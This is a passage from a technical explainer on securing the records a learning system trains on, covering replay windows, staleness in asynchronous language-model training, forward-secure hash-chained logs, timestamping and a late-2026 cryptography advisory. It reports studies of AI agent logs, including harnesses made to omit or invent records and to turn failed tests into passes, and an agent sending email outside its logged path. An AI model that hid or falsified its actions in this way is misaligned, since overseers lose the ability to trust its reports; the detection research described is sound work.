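In a simulator, the receiver can rerun the environment as well. The verifier in *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) starts from the recorded random seed, repeats each recorded action, and compares the resulting state and reward with the log. A match shows that the log is reproducible, but not that the training run named in it produced it. The receiver can't rerun a drive on a real track, so for the car it can check only the arithmetic.

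### Records that arrive out of order without an attack

Networks often reorder packets by accident, and IPsec tolerates this with a sliding window. The right edge of the window is the highest sequence number received so far with a valid tag. By default the window covers 64 numbers, and every implementation has to support at least 32. The receiver accepts each number in the window once and rejects any number to the left of the window. A valid packet with a higher number moves the window forward. *IPsec Anti-Replay Algorithm without Bit Shifting* (Zhang and Tsou, 2012) describes how to do this with little computation, by moving an index around a ring of memory blocks.

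The window prevents replays but does not restore the order of the records. At 20 pictures a second, 64 numbers cover 3.2 seconds, so an eight-step delay falls well within the window. The learner still has to sort the records by step before using them.

A receiver also has to decide how long to wait for late records. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, distinguish when the environment generates a state, when the learner receives it, and when the learner uses it. Their learner assumes a maximum delay and uses each state only when that much time has passed since it was generated, even if it arrived sooner. This turns random delays into a constant one. In tests on simulated bodies with maximum delays of 5, 10 and 20 steps, it performed almost identically to a learner with a constant delay of the same length, and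 better than earlier methods for random delays.

This would also help against an attacker. If signed step numbers determine when the learner uses each state, delaying a state by less than the maximum has no effect. But the learner would always act on information as old as the maximum delay. Even with a maximum of five steps, the model car would steer by a picture that is a quarter of a second old.

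### Training while other machines collect data

In reinforcement learning for language models, some machines generate answers while others update the model's weights. In asynchronous training, neither group waits for the other, so an answer may come from a model that is several updates old. Developers therefore label each record with a policy version, a number identifying the weights that produced the answer. A capture time would be less useful here because it doesn't show how many updates have happened since.

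The weights can also change halfway through a long answer. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, record the version for every token (a word or piece of a word) and divide the average lag into two parts:

average lag = lag from generation + lag from waiting

For example, suppose the four tokens of a short answer come from model versions 10, 10, 11 and 12. The trainer is at version 12 when the answer is finished and at version 15 when it uses the answer. The tokens are then 5, 5, 4 and 3 versions old, an average of 4.25. Of that average, 1.25 built up during generation and 3 while the answer waited.

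A small lag seems to do little harm. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) found in *INTELLECT-2* that a small model trained on data up to four steps old learned as well as one trained synchronously. In *DORA* (2026), answers one version old were correct as often as fresh ones on equally difficult problems, although this comparison doesn't measure the effect of training on them. Larger lags are riskier. Li and colleagues found that early learning slowed as they admitted older data, most clearly at a limit of eight updates. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that growing lag causes instability late in training.

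The simplest response is to discard old data. *Motif 3* (2026) rejects anything more than one update old and waits for newer answers if too few remain. *Let It Flow* (2025) sets a maximum gap between the current model version and the one that began the answer. But an age limit removes more long answers, which take more time to generate, and hard problems tend to need long answers. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) excludes systems with such limits from its mathematical analysis for this reason. An attacker who could slow down certain tasks could use this bias to keep them out of training.

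*LoongSage* (2026) compares three ways to schedule the work, using a sequence number for each group of answers to the same prompt. If training uses B groups per update and allows a lag of S updates, at most B × (1 + S) groups can be in progress or waiting. With no further rule, short answers finish first and crowd out long ones. A hard limit on how far new groups may run ahead of the oldest unfinished one keeps the lag near S updates, but one slow group can stop generation. The third method, a compromise, lets generation continue but accepts a finished group only if it is within B places of the oldest one outstanding.

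The stricter windows in LoongSage depend on the oldest outstanding item, while IPsec's depends on the newest. If an attacker delays a single record, a receiver using IPsec's rule eventually gives up on it and continues, but under LoongSage's hard limit the whole system waits for it.

Other systems try to keep part of the old data. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) ignores only the tokens that are too old and learns from the rest of the answer. Li and colleagues count waiting time in full but discount generation time if the updated model still assigns the earlier tokens about the same probability. With this filter, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 18.7% higher than in unfiltered asynchronous training of the same duration.

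Removing one answer can also affect others, because many of these methods score each answer against the rest of its group. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes an optional filter that drops the whole group if one answer is too old. If more than half of a group's answers are still valid, Solar Open 2 fills the gaps with copies of them. Otherwise, it drops the group.

Training a language model also requires tying each reward to the exact tokens the model generated. The surrounding software often passes on text instead of tokens, and converting the text back can give a different sequence. The trainer would then reward tokens that the model never generated. *GLM-5* (2026) and LoongSage avoid this by keeping the original tokens. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) also stores the probability the model gave each token during generation, because the trainer's software may compute a slightly different value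 later. Jaghouar and colleagues instead recomputed the probabilities, because those from their generating software were numerically unstable.

A policy version is only a claim by the machine that generated the answer. A signature would show which machine made the claim, but not whether it was true. Jaghouar and colleagues had to deal with this directly, because they accepted answers from computers that anyone could contribute. A contributor could save money by running a smaller model, or choose only easy problems. To prevent the second, they computed the random seed that selects the problems:

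seed = node address × step + number of submissions for this step

A validator can repeat the selection and see whether the machine worked on the problems it was given. Each machine also submits a compact fingerprint of the network's internal values as it generates an answer. To check the model, a trusted validator recomputes these values for a random sample of submissions. If a submission fails, the system rejects it and expels the machine that sent it.

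### Who has to be convinced?

Whether to use a MAC or a digital signature depends on who will check the record. If only the onboard computer has to verify that a picture came from the camera, a MAC is enough. The computer can rule out having made the tag itself, so the camera must have made it.

That argument fails if a third device has the same key. If the camera, the position sensor and the reward program all shared a key, any of them could forge the others' records. Giving each stream its own key prevents this. MAVLink's "signature" is a MAC in the terms used here, because both ends of a link make and check it with one shared secret.

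An outsider, such as an accident investigator or a laboratory that wants to train on the car's data, needs a digital signature, since the onboard computer could have made every MAC itself. The car could also use both. The camera would attach a MAC to every picture for the computer and sign the latest hash at the end of each drive. Because of the hash chain, that signature covers the whole drive.

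A signature also makes it hard for the signer to deny having made a record, unless someone has stolen the key. Fernandez reduces that risk by requiring signatures from several people for one decision. In a test that required two signatures, all 2,000 attempts with a single stolen key failed.

Outsiders can check a record's tag only if someone has kept it. MAVLink advises developers to remove the tags before saving messages in telemetry logs, so that attackers cannot collect them and use them to attack the key. A learner can still check the tags as messages arrive, but anyone who trains on the log later cannot.

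## How can a missing record be noticed?

A missing record is easy to notice when it leaves a gap in the middle of a stream, such as a jump from picture 411 to picture 413. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a design for investigating harm done by groups of AI agents, uses such gaps as live alarms. It puts recording programs at five points an agent must pass through to act, such as tool calls and messages to other agents. Each recorder numbers its own entries, so a missing entry shows up as soon as the next one arrives.

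A missing record leaves a gap in the sequence numbers only if the source numbered it before it was lost. If a camera's software discards a picture before numbering the rest, the numbers continue without a gap. Sardianos and colleagues note the same limit in their own design, which can only show omissions on the channels it watches. A gap also becomes visible only when a later record arrives, so sequence numbers alone can't show that records are missing from the end of a stream.

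### When the newest records disappear

The toy hash chain for the position sensor had three records, with the hashes 15, 10 and 74. If someone deletes the second record, the chain breaks, because the third record contains the second's hash, 10, and the record now before it has the hash 15. If someone deletes the third record instead, which is called tail truncation, the first two still match and the chain verifies.

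An intruder has good reason to delete the newest records. Ma and Tsudik (2008) point out in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that these are the entries from just before the break-in. Someone who had tampered with the car's rewards for the last ten minutes of a drive could delete those records, and the drive would appear to have ended ten minutes earlier. On a live stream, the attacker can block everything after picture 412, which leaves the receiver with an unbroken series of 412 pictures.

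A heartbeat is a message that a source sends at a fixed interval, even when it has no new data. Suppose a person uses a remote control to rate the car's driving at irregular times, so a minute without a rating is normal. If the remote also sends "latest rating: 17" every second, a receiver with only 16 ratings can detect that one is missing. If the heartbeats stop, the receiver can detect that after one second plus the longest normal network delay. Each heartbeat needs its own tag and sequence number, or an attacker could keep replaying "latest rating: 16".

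The car's camera doesn't need separate heartbeats while it is running, since it should deliver a picture every 50 milliseconds. Ma and Tsudik considered recording at a fixed rate as a way to tell a distant server how long a log should be. They objected that most logs record events, which are unevenly spaced, so a fixed rate would waste computing power and storage. A heartbeat that contains only a count is smaller than a full record, but a battery-powered sensor still has to wake up to send it.

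Checkpoints can reveal missing records even when records aren't made at a fixed rate. The car sends a server a signed statement such as "three records, latest hash 74". If the log later has only two records, or has three but ends in a different hash, it won't match the server's copy. Records newer than the last checkpoint remain unprotected, so with one checkpoint per minute, an intruder could delete up to 1,200 pictures without contradicting a checkpoint.

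The other party can be another logging machine instead of a server. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey (1998) also let machines record their latest hashes in each other's logs. If the camera and the position sensor did this, an intruder in the camera would have to alter the sensor's log too. How often a machine should send data outside depends on how often the designer expects break-ins. If an attacker might take over a machine every minute, Schneier and Kelsey would send its entries to a trusted machine at least once a minute.

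### Keys that last for one record

An intruder who takes over a signer normally gets its key, and could use it to rewrite the whole log with valid tags. Schneier and Kelsey prevent this by replacing the key after every record. Before the drive, the car's computer and a trusted server agree on a first key. For each record, the computer then does the following:

1. It adds the record to the hash chain.
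2. It makes a MAC of the chain's latest hash with the current key.
3. It hashes the current key to get the next one.
4. It erases the current key for good.

Suppose an intruder breaks in after record 500 and finds key 501. The intruder can hash it to get key 502, but would have to reverse the hash function to get key 300, and so can't make a valid tag for an altered record 300. The server still has the first key, so it can derive all the others and check every tag.

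This property is called forward security. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, developed it for secret-key methods in general and applied it to access logs, in work dating back to 1998. According to Ma and Tsudik, the key in Bellare and Yee's logging design changes once per period, and the machine ends each period by adding an entry that gives the number of records from that period.

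The server has to check every tag, not just the last one. The hashes in the chain don't depend on a key, so the intruder can alter record 300, recompute all the hashes after it, and use key 501 to put a valid tag on the newest one. Ma and Tsudik found that Schneier and Kelsey's procedure for checking a log while it is still on the machine would accept the altered log, because the server checks only the last tag. The old tag on record 300 no longer matches, but the server doesn't detect this until it has the full log and checks each tag.

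Replacing keys does not prevent tail truncation either. If the intruder deletes records 451 to 500, the first 450 still have valid tags, so a log that ends there looks intact. If the car keeps recording, record 501 exposes the gap, which the intruder cannot fill without key 451.

Ma and Tsudik solve this with a single tag for the whole log, which the computer updates after each record:

new log tag = hash(old log tag, MAC of the new record)

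The computer then erases the old log tag, the record's own MAC and the key. After record 500, only the tag for all 500 records is left. To pass off a log of 450 records as the full log, the intruder would need the log tag from just after record 450, which can't be recomputed without the erased keys.

However, checking one record now requires going through the whole log. If the computer kept the separate MACs to avoid this, anyone could combine the first 450 into a valid log tag, since combining them takes no key. Ma and Tsudik had to extend the method to prevent such forgery. An intruder could also restore a backup of the log made at record 450, which contains the right tag for 450 records.

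Opening and closing entries help reveal deleted records. The opening entry shows the trusted server from the start that the log exists, so an intruder can't delete the whole log and deny it existed. When the drive ends normally, the computer adds a closing entry and erases its last key. An intruder who shortens the log to 450 records can't add a closing entry without key 451, so a missing closing entry may mean that records were deleted.

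These methods protect only the records written before the break-in, because afterwards the intruder can make the machine write anything. Preventing deletion, rather than just detecting it, requires hardware that can't erase data, such as the write-once disks and paper printouts that Schneier and Kelsey mention.

### Restarts and crashes

Since a sequence number must never repeat under the same key, the camera has to store something that survives a power cut. Saving the counter after every picture would take 72,000 writes an hour. The camera can instead save only the run number, which takes one write per start. It raises the run number before taking the first picture, then counts from 1 again.

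But a crash ends the run without a closing entry, so the receiver can't tell whether the last picture it received was the last one the camera took. An attacker could drop a second's worth of pictures and then cut the camera's power to make the loss look like part of the crash. The last heartbeat or checkpoint limits how much can go missing this way.

If the key changes with each record, the system must keep the newest key through a restart and permanently erase the old ones. Restoring the car's computer from last week's backup would bring back last week's key. An intruder who found it could derive every later key and rewrite every record made since.

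A crash can also cut off the end of a log without any attacker. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, studied software that decides whether an AI agent may carry out a tool call, such as refunding a customer 450 dollars. The software adds each decision to a hash chain in a database and answers the agent only after the database has safely stored the decision. If it can't store the decision, it doesn't give the agent one.

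Shaw tested this with 13 kinds of fault, such as killing the database, cutting its network connection or filling its storage. There were five runs for each fault and five with no fault, making 70 runs and 155,946 requests in total. The test program kept its own list of the decisions it received and compared it with the chain after each run. None of the 125,112 decisions it received was missing from the chain. When Shaw killed the decision software itself, the restarted copy continued the chain without repair, because the chain's latest position was in the database.

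For comparison, Shaw switched the database to delayed writing, in which it reports a record as saved shortly before the record reaches the disk. In five runs, killing the database lost a total of 7 decisions that had already been sent, with at least one lost in each run. Every chain still verified because the loss had only shortened it. The test program detected the loss because it had kept its own record of the answers.

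Storing the records safely slowed the system. One customer could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second if 99% of the answers had to arrive within half a second, and the figure ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 across repetitions. Because the records form a chain, the software has to write each customer's records one at a time. The model car produces 60 records a second if it logs every picture, steering command and reward, which would be slightly too many for one such chain.

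Shaw built both the software and the test, which covered accidents one at a time on a single laptop. The test did not include a power cut or a dishonest operator. A dishonest operator could delete the newest decisions, and in Shaw's exports up to several hundred at a time were not yet covered by a checkpoint.

The chain also held 287 decisions that the requester never received and 4,548 that took more than two seconds, by which time the agent's software would have stopped waiting. A recorded decision therefore doesn't prove that the agent acted on it. Similarly, if a learner stored every reward before using it, the log would show which rewards were available for learning, but not which ones had changed the weights.

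### An unaltered log can still be incomplete

The methods described so far protect existing records. A program that never records a particular event can still number, chain and sign the rest correctly.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example. A firm states that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log has a valid signature and contains three such emails, but the firm's mail gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

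Zhao also proves that no check of the agent's log alone can support the firm's statement. In one possible history, the agent sends emails A and B, both with approval. In another, it also sends email C without approval and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so any method that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both. "True" would be wrong in the second history and "false" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecided". Signatures don't help, and neither do checkpoints of the entries the agent submits, because these are also the same in both histories.

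The proof assumes that no independent record would reveal the extra email. This assumption fails if every outgoing email must pass through the mail gateway, because an auditor can then check each of the two logs against the other. The statement is easier to refute than to support, since a single email that provably lacked approval is enough to refute it.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on real software in *HEARSAY*. An AI agent runs inside a harness, the program that calls the language model, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming harness, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as it should have, because nobody had changed the log after the harness wrote it.

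Dai and colleagues also kept a ledger outside the harness that recorded everything passing between harness and model, every program started and every file changed. They compared it with the log to find events that had been left out of the log or made up, and this exposed all 28 lies.

That was an easy test, because the researchers knew what they had falsified. For a harder one, they set the comparison rules before making 84 new runs with a different model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered logs. It also revealed a fault that nobody had deliberately introduced in SWE-agent, another widely used harness, which accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one similar reason in 19 of its 28 runs.

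An outside ledger helps only if its operator is honest and the harness can neither write to it nor bypass it. Even then, the ledger can miss a false result if the harness sends the model the same false result that it writes in the log. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing failed software test results to passes before they reached the model or the log. The record of messages contained the false passes, but the record of programs run showed the original failures, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

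For the model car, the position sensor's signed readings can be used to check for missing rewards, since there should be one reward for each reading. If there are 1,200 readings and 1,195 rewards, five rewards are missing, even if the reward program's numbering has no gaps. Detecting readings that the position sensor itself left out would require another source.

### What should the learner do at a gap?

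The learner can wait for the missing record, stop, or go on without it. Waiting works well if the record is only late. Lee and colleagues' learner, for example, uses each state only after all the earlier ones, which is safe as long as every state eventually arrives. If an attacker permanently drops one, the learner will wait forever unless it has a deadline after which it treats the record as lost.

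Stopping is the most cautious choice, and how disruptive it is depends on what stops. If a reward is missing, the car can pause its weight updates and keep driving with its current policy, but if the pictures are missing, the car may have to stop. A rule that pauses learning at every gap would also let an attacker delay training by dropping a record now and then.

Shaw's software lets its operator choose what happens when no decision arrives. It can block the agent's action, or allow it and write a marker showing that the action ran without a decision. A learner could write similar markers for missing rewards, so that anyone who later trains on the log can see where the gaps are.

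Many learners would discard the incomplete tuple, and an attacker can exploit this. Suppose a learner is choosing between two arms and has tried each 100 times. Arm A succeeds 60% of the time and arm B 50%. The attacker can hide results but can't alter them.

| Records the learner sees | Successes | Failures | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, all results | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| A, with 21 successes hidden | 39 | 40 | 49% |
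| B, all results | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| B, with 21 failures hidden | 50 | 29 | 63% |

Hiding 21 of A's 60 successes, just over a third, makes A look worse than B. Every result that the learner sees is genuine and belongs to the right arm. In general, if the better arm succeeds with probability a and the other with probability b, the attacker has to hide more than this share of the better arm's successes:

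(a − b) / (a × (1 − b))

The closer the arms' success rates are, the fewer successes the attacker has to hide. With rates of 51% and 50%, hiding about 4% of the better arm's successes would be enough.

The learner can detect missing results by comparing the number of trials with the number of results it received. It tried A 100 times but received only 79 results. If all 21 missing results were failures, A's success rate would be 39%, and if all were successes, it would be 60%. B's rate of 50% lies between the two, so the results don't justify choosing B over A. The learner could also detect that only A's results are missing. But if an attacker also hides 21 of B's failures, A and B are missing the same number of results, and B appears much better than A.

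To drop rewards selectively, the attacker has to know which results are successes. Encrypting the rewards on the network would force an attacker there to drop them blindly, which would slow learning but not favour either arm. Encryption would not stop the attacker Sarkar and colleagues describe, who can read the learner's memory.

### Learning methods that tolerate delay

Some learners can continue to act when observations are late. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) sorts the methods for this into five families. They add past observations and actions to the learner's input, give its network a memory, predict the present state, train the learner on many different delays, or restrict it to actions that meet safety constraints.

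Adding past actions is the most direct approach. If the newest picture the car has is from three steps ago, its input becomes

picture from step t − 3, followed by the steering commands from steps t − 3, t − 2 and t − 1

The learner can use these to work out roughly where the car is now, but the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the delay. With ten possible steering angles, a delay of three steps gives 1,000 command sequences for every picture, and a delay of five gives 100,000. A network with memory avoids the long input but is harder to train, especially when a reward depends on something that happened much earlier.

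In Lee and colleagues' tests with random delays, SAC, a standard algorithm that doesn't account for delays, did about as well as acting at random. Their method adds past actions to the policy's input but estimates values from the original states, which keeps the number of inputs to that estimate small.

These methods help with steering when a picture is late or lost. They can't recover a lost reward, so they don't help with arm A's hidden successes. Lee and colleagues also draw their delays at random, whereas an attacker could time the longest delays to coincide with the sharpest bends.

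### Overload or attack?

A gap shows that a record is missing but not why. Alves Neto notes that networks lose and delay packets all the time because of interference and changing traffic. Shaw's software handles at most 64 requests at once and rejects any beyond that without recording anything, and the requester gets the same error message as when the service is down. An attacker can also cause a real overload by flooding the network.

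Accidental losses don't have to be random either. If the car's camera compresses its pictures, a cluttered bend may produce larger files than a plain straight stretch, so a busy network would lose more pictures in bends. The learner would then receive too few pictures of bends, just as if an attacker had dropped them. Counting gaps separately for each action and each part of the track is therefore useful whatever the cause.

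The source can narrow down the cause by reporting its own losses. If the camera signs a note that it discarded pictures 412 to 414 because its memory was full, the network didn't cause that gap. A gap without such a note suggests that the pictures were lost between the camera and the receiver, or that the camera crashed before it could write one.

Missing records that turn up later are better evidence. Suppose the arms keep copies of their results, and the learner recovers the 21 that were missing for A. If all 21 are successes, bad luck is a poor explanation, because the chance of this would be less than 1 in 45,000 if the losses had nothing to do with the outcome.

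## What does a timestamp prove, and for how long?

If missing results later turn up in a source's own storage, their timestamps can't show whether the source recorded them at the time or fabricated them afterwards. For example, when the car's camera signs picture 412 with a capture time of 14:03:20.60, the signature shows only that the camera attached that time to the picture.

A timestamp is better evidence when it comes from a third party with no stake in the recorded time. A timestamping service receives the hash of some data, adds the time from its own clock, and signs the hash and time together.

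### From request to token

Most such services use a protocol known as RFC 3161, which Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) set out in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. For the model car, it would work like this:

1. The car hashes its data and sends the service the hash, the name of the hash function and a nonce.
2. The service checks that the hash has the right length. It adds the time and a serial number that it never reuses, and signs everything with a key reserved for this purpose. The result is called a token.
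3. The car checks the signature and makes sure that the token contains its own hash and nonce. The nonce prevents an attacker from answering with an old token. The car then stores the token with the data.
4. Years later, a verifier hashes the data again and compares the result with the hash in the token. The verifier also checks the service's signature and its certificate, a statement in which another organisation vouches that the public key belongs to the service.

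The service receives only the hash, so the pictures stay private. The token doesn't identify the car. To show where the pictures came from, the camera has to sign them before the car requests the token.

A token dated T shows that the data existed no later than T, but not that the camera captured them at T. If the car submits last year's pictures today, it gets a valid token with today's date.

This upper bound helps detect later rewriting. Suppose the car hits a wall at 14:10, and its log has a token from 14:11. An investigator then knows that nobody has changed the log since 14:11. But a learner also needs protection from stale data, which an upper bound can't detect. A reward that an attacker has held back for an hour gets a token as easily as a new one.

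### If the service is dishonest

A dishonest service could set its clock back and sign a token with last year's date. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed procedures that make false dating infeasible even if the service colludes with a client. One of them links all requests in a hash chain, so each client's certificate depends on the requests before it.

We can show how this works with the toy hash from the position sensor's log, which multiplies the current value by 7, adds the new value and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the service's chain stands at 20 when three clients submit the values 12, 30 and 45. The service then tries to insert a backdated document with the value 25 after the first request.

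| Client | Value | Honest chain | Chain with the insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital | 12 | 52 | 52 |
| The backdated document | 25 | – | 89 |
| The car | 30 | 94 | 53 |
| A newspaper archive | 45 | 03 | 16 |

The car's certificate contains the previous link, 52, so it would not match the altered chain. In the 1991 scheme, the service also tells each client who came next, so a verifier can ask the next client for a matching certificate. This check can fail if the service colludes with several clients or if clients lose their certificates.

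Publishing the latest hash, or head, of the chain removes the need to find other clients. If 03 is printed in a newspaper that thousands of people have, the service can't replace it with 16. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and the *New York Times* was still printing its current hash in 2018, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020).

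The more often a service publishes, the less time it has to alter the record. A service that publishes weekly in a newspaper could still rearrange this week's requests if no client's certificate contradicted the change, but it can't add anything to that week once the newspaper is out. Even with linking, a timestamp gives only an upper bound on when the data was captured, not the capture time itself.

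### Adding a lower bound

A photograph of someone holding today's newspaper can't be older than the newspaper. Similarly, a data record that includes a public value nobody could have predicted can't be older than that value. Randomness beacons publish such values at regular intervals. The one developed by NIST, the US standards agency, publishes 512 random bits every minute.

The nonce at the start of a drive already gives the car's computer this bound, but an outsider doesn't know when the computer chose the nonce and so needs a public value.

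Suppose the car puts the beacon value from 14:02:00 in the first record of run 7. The first minute of driving then produces pictures 1 to 1,200, with capture times from 14:03:00.05 to 14:04:00.00. Because of the hash chain, they all depend on the beacon value. The car computes a Merkle root for the batch and sends it to a timestamping service. The token is dated 14:04:02, with a stated accuracy of one second. Therefore

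14:02:00 ≤ time at which the car made the records ≤ 14:04:03

The interval is 2 minutes and 3 seconds long. The camera's capture times fit inside it, but they would also fit if the camera had taken every picture half a minute earlier.

The car can narrow the next interval by adding the token to its chain as soon as the token arrives. Nobody but the service could have predicted its signature, so records after that point can't be older than 14:04:01. If the next token is dated 14:05:02, they can't be newer than 14:05:03, an interval of 62 seconds. But both bounds then depend on the same service, whereas with the beacon, the lower bound depends on the beacon's operator, who could leak a value before publishing it.

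### Old footage in a new batch

The lower bound applies to the records, but the images inside them may be older. Someone with the camera's key could take last month's footage of a dry track, put it into new records with today's beacon value and capture times, and send the root to the service. The chain, the signatures and the token would all be valid, because the pixels don't depend on the beacon value.

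In the newspaper photograph, the unpredictable value is part of the scene. Similarly, the car could drive past a screen showing the current beacon value. A forger would then have to edit the value into the old footage before the batch gets its token. A minute is very little time to do this by hand, but it may be enough for a program.

Alternatively, the camera's hardware could sign only what its image chip has just measured. The lower bound would then apply to the capture too, for as long as the hardware resisted tampering. But someone could still play old footage on a screen in front of the lens.

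### Fifty milliseconds is too short

An outside service can't reliably order the car's pictures because they are taken too close together. Under Adams and colleagues' rules, a verifier can normally order two tokens only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies. If each token is accurate to one second, their times must differ by more than two seconds, and the car takes 40 pictures in two seconds.

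A service can also promise that its tokens always show the order in which it issued them, whatever their accuracy. But requests can arrive out of order. If the request for picture 412 takes 80 milliseconds to reach the service, and the request for picture 413 is sent less than 60 milliseconds later and takes 20, picture 413 gets the earlier token. An attacker on the network could cause this deliberately.

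The car should therefore use its own sequence numbers for order and the timestamping service for dates. Sending one request per minute takes 60 requests an hour, while stamping every picture, steering command and reward separately would take 216,000. A minute's batch holds 3,600 records from the three streams, and the Merkle proof for any one of them needs at most 12 neighbouring hashes.

Anchoring a batch also fixes the order of its records. Until the car sends the root, whoever controls the signers can rearrange the records from the last minute of driving. After that, any change would produce a root that differs from the one the car sent. If the car loses its connection or an attacker blocks its requests for ten minutes, the upper bound on when the records were made becomes ten minutes looser, but the sequence numbers continue as before.

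### When evidence grows old

A token depends on a key and on algorithms, and either can fail before the data lose their value. If a service retires a key that nobody has stolen, tokens from before the key's revocation can remain valid under the rules from Adams and colleagues. If someone has stolen the key, none of its tokens can be trusted, even old ones, because the thief can forge a token with any past date. A log of every token the service issued, or a second token from another service, may help to separate real tokens from forgeries.

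A weakness in the signature algorithm is worse, because it affects every service that uses it. The second token then helps only if it uses a different signature algorithm.

The remedy is to renew the evidence before the old algorithm fails. For example, the car's batch gets token A in 2026. By 2028 its signature algorithm looks weak, although nobody can forge signatures yet, so the archive obtains token B, which covers token A and uses a stronger algorithm. In 2031 someone breaks the old algorithm. A verifier in 2035 can reason as follows:

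1. Token B shows that token A existed in 2028.
2. In 2028 nobody could have forged token A.
3. Token A is therefore genuine, and the batch existed in 2026.

If the archive had waited until 2032, the second step would fail because token A could be a forgery from 2031, even though token B would be just as valid.

*Evidence Record Syntax* (RFC 4998), a 2007 internet standard, describes two kinds of renewal. If only the signature is at risk, the archive hashes the old token and gets a new token for the hash. It doesn't have to read the pictures again, and one new token can cover thousands of old ones through a Merkle tree. If the hash function is at risk, the archive has to hash all the data and the old evidence again with a stronger function. Otherwise, an attacker might find different pictures that match the old root.

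The hash that a linked service prints in a newspaper has no signature, so a broken signature algorithm doesn't affect it. Haber and Stornetta write in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that the security of such a scheme depends on one-way hash functions and on certain hash values remaining available, so someone has to keep copies of the newspapers.

### The disclosures of December 2026

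On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", which gave anyone who relies on old signatures reason to check them. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that day the NSA told the owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

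Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement on 5 December.

| Question | The companies' public answer |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at both companies, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| Where are the weaknesses? | In the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet |
| Which algorithms have them? | No answer |
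| How would an attack work? | Withheld |
| When did the companies find them? | "In recent months", with the exact timelines withheld |
| Do they affect NIST's post-quantum standards? | No |
| Are they an immediate threat to the public? | No |

The two companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. NIST (2026) also called for a much faster transition and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency was calmer and, according to *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026), referred organisations to its existing timetable, under which they should finish the most important work by 1 January 2031.

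Specialists disagree about which algorithms are weak. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) examines the NSA's list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. The list includes elliptic-curve methods, except those on two larger curves, but not RSA, an older and widely used method. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which include the common signature methods P-256 and Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already recommended the larger P-384 curve and RSA with long keys, so the list could look the same without any new attack.

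The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was broken. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate*, could not confirm this, and noted Schneier's warning that "broken" can mean weaker than designed without being exploitable in practice. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. Google didn't explain why it singled out P-256, and Martin suggests it may simply be following the NSA's guidance.

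More details may be slow to appear. On 7 December, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the agency was considering sweeping limits on AI companies' cryptography research.

Small devices often sign with P-256 or Ed25519, whose signatures take only 64 bytes, far fewer than post-quantum ones. If Valsorda is right, an attacker may become able to break these methods, and could then sign false pictures in the name of the car's camera or forge tokens from any timestamping service that used them. The car's hash chains and MACs don't use elliptic curves, so this attack wouldn't affect them. It also wouldn't affect a token with an RSA signature, which could still show that a camera's old signature existed before anyone could forge it.

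But archive owners don't know when forgery became possible. The companies say the weaknesses have always existed, so someone else may have found them earlier. An archive that renews its tokens now can show that the tokens existed in December 2026, but it can't rule out an earlier forgery unless it has other evidence, such as a published hash. Waiting to renew them would extend the period in which they could have been forged.

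Verifiers also have to stop accepting the old algorithm for new evidence. Hurst points out that if attackers can forge certificates under an old authority's key, everyone who still trusts that key remains exposed, even after adding its replacement. For timestamps, a verifier could set a cutoff date and accept a token under the old algorithm only if stronger evidence shows that the token existed before that date.

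Post-quantum signatures may fail too. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to be post-quantum. No production system was affected. An archive with both a post-quantum timestamp token and a hash printed in a newspaper would still have a usable date if the signature scheme failed.

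## What if the clock is wrong?

An outside timestamping service can't order pictures taken 50 milliseconds apart, so the car's sensors have to supply their own capture times. The camera and the position sensor each have a clock, and no two clocks run at exactly the same speed. *Encryption is Futile* (Annessi, Fabini and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical difference of up to 10 parts per million. At that rate, two clocks that agree at the start of a drive are 36 milliseconds apart after an hour. After 83 minutes they are 50 milliseconds apart, which is the full interval between pictures.

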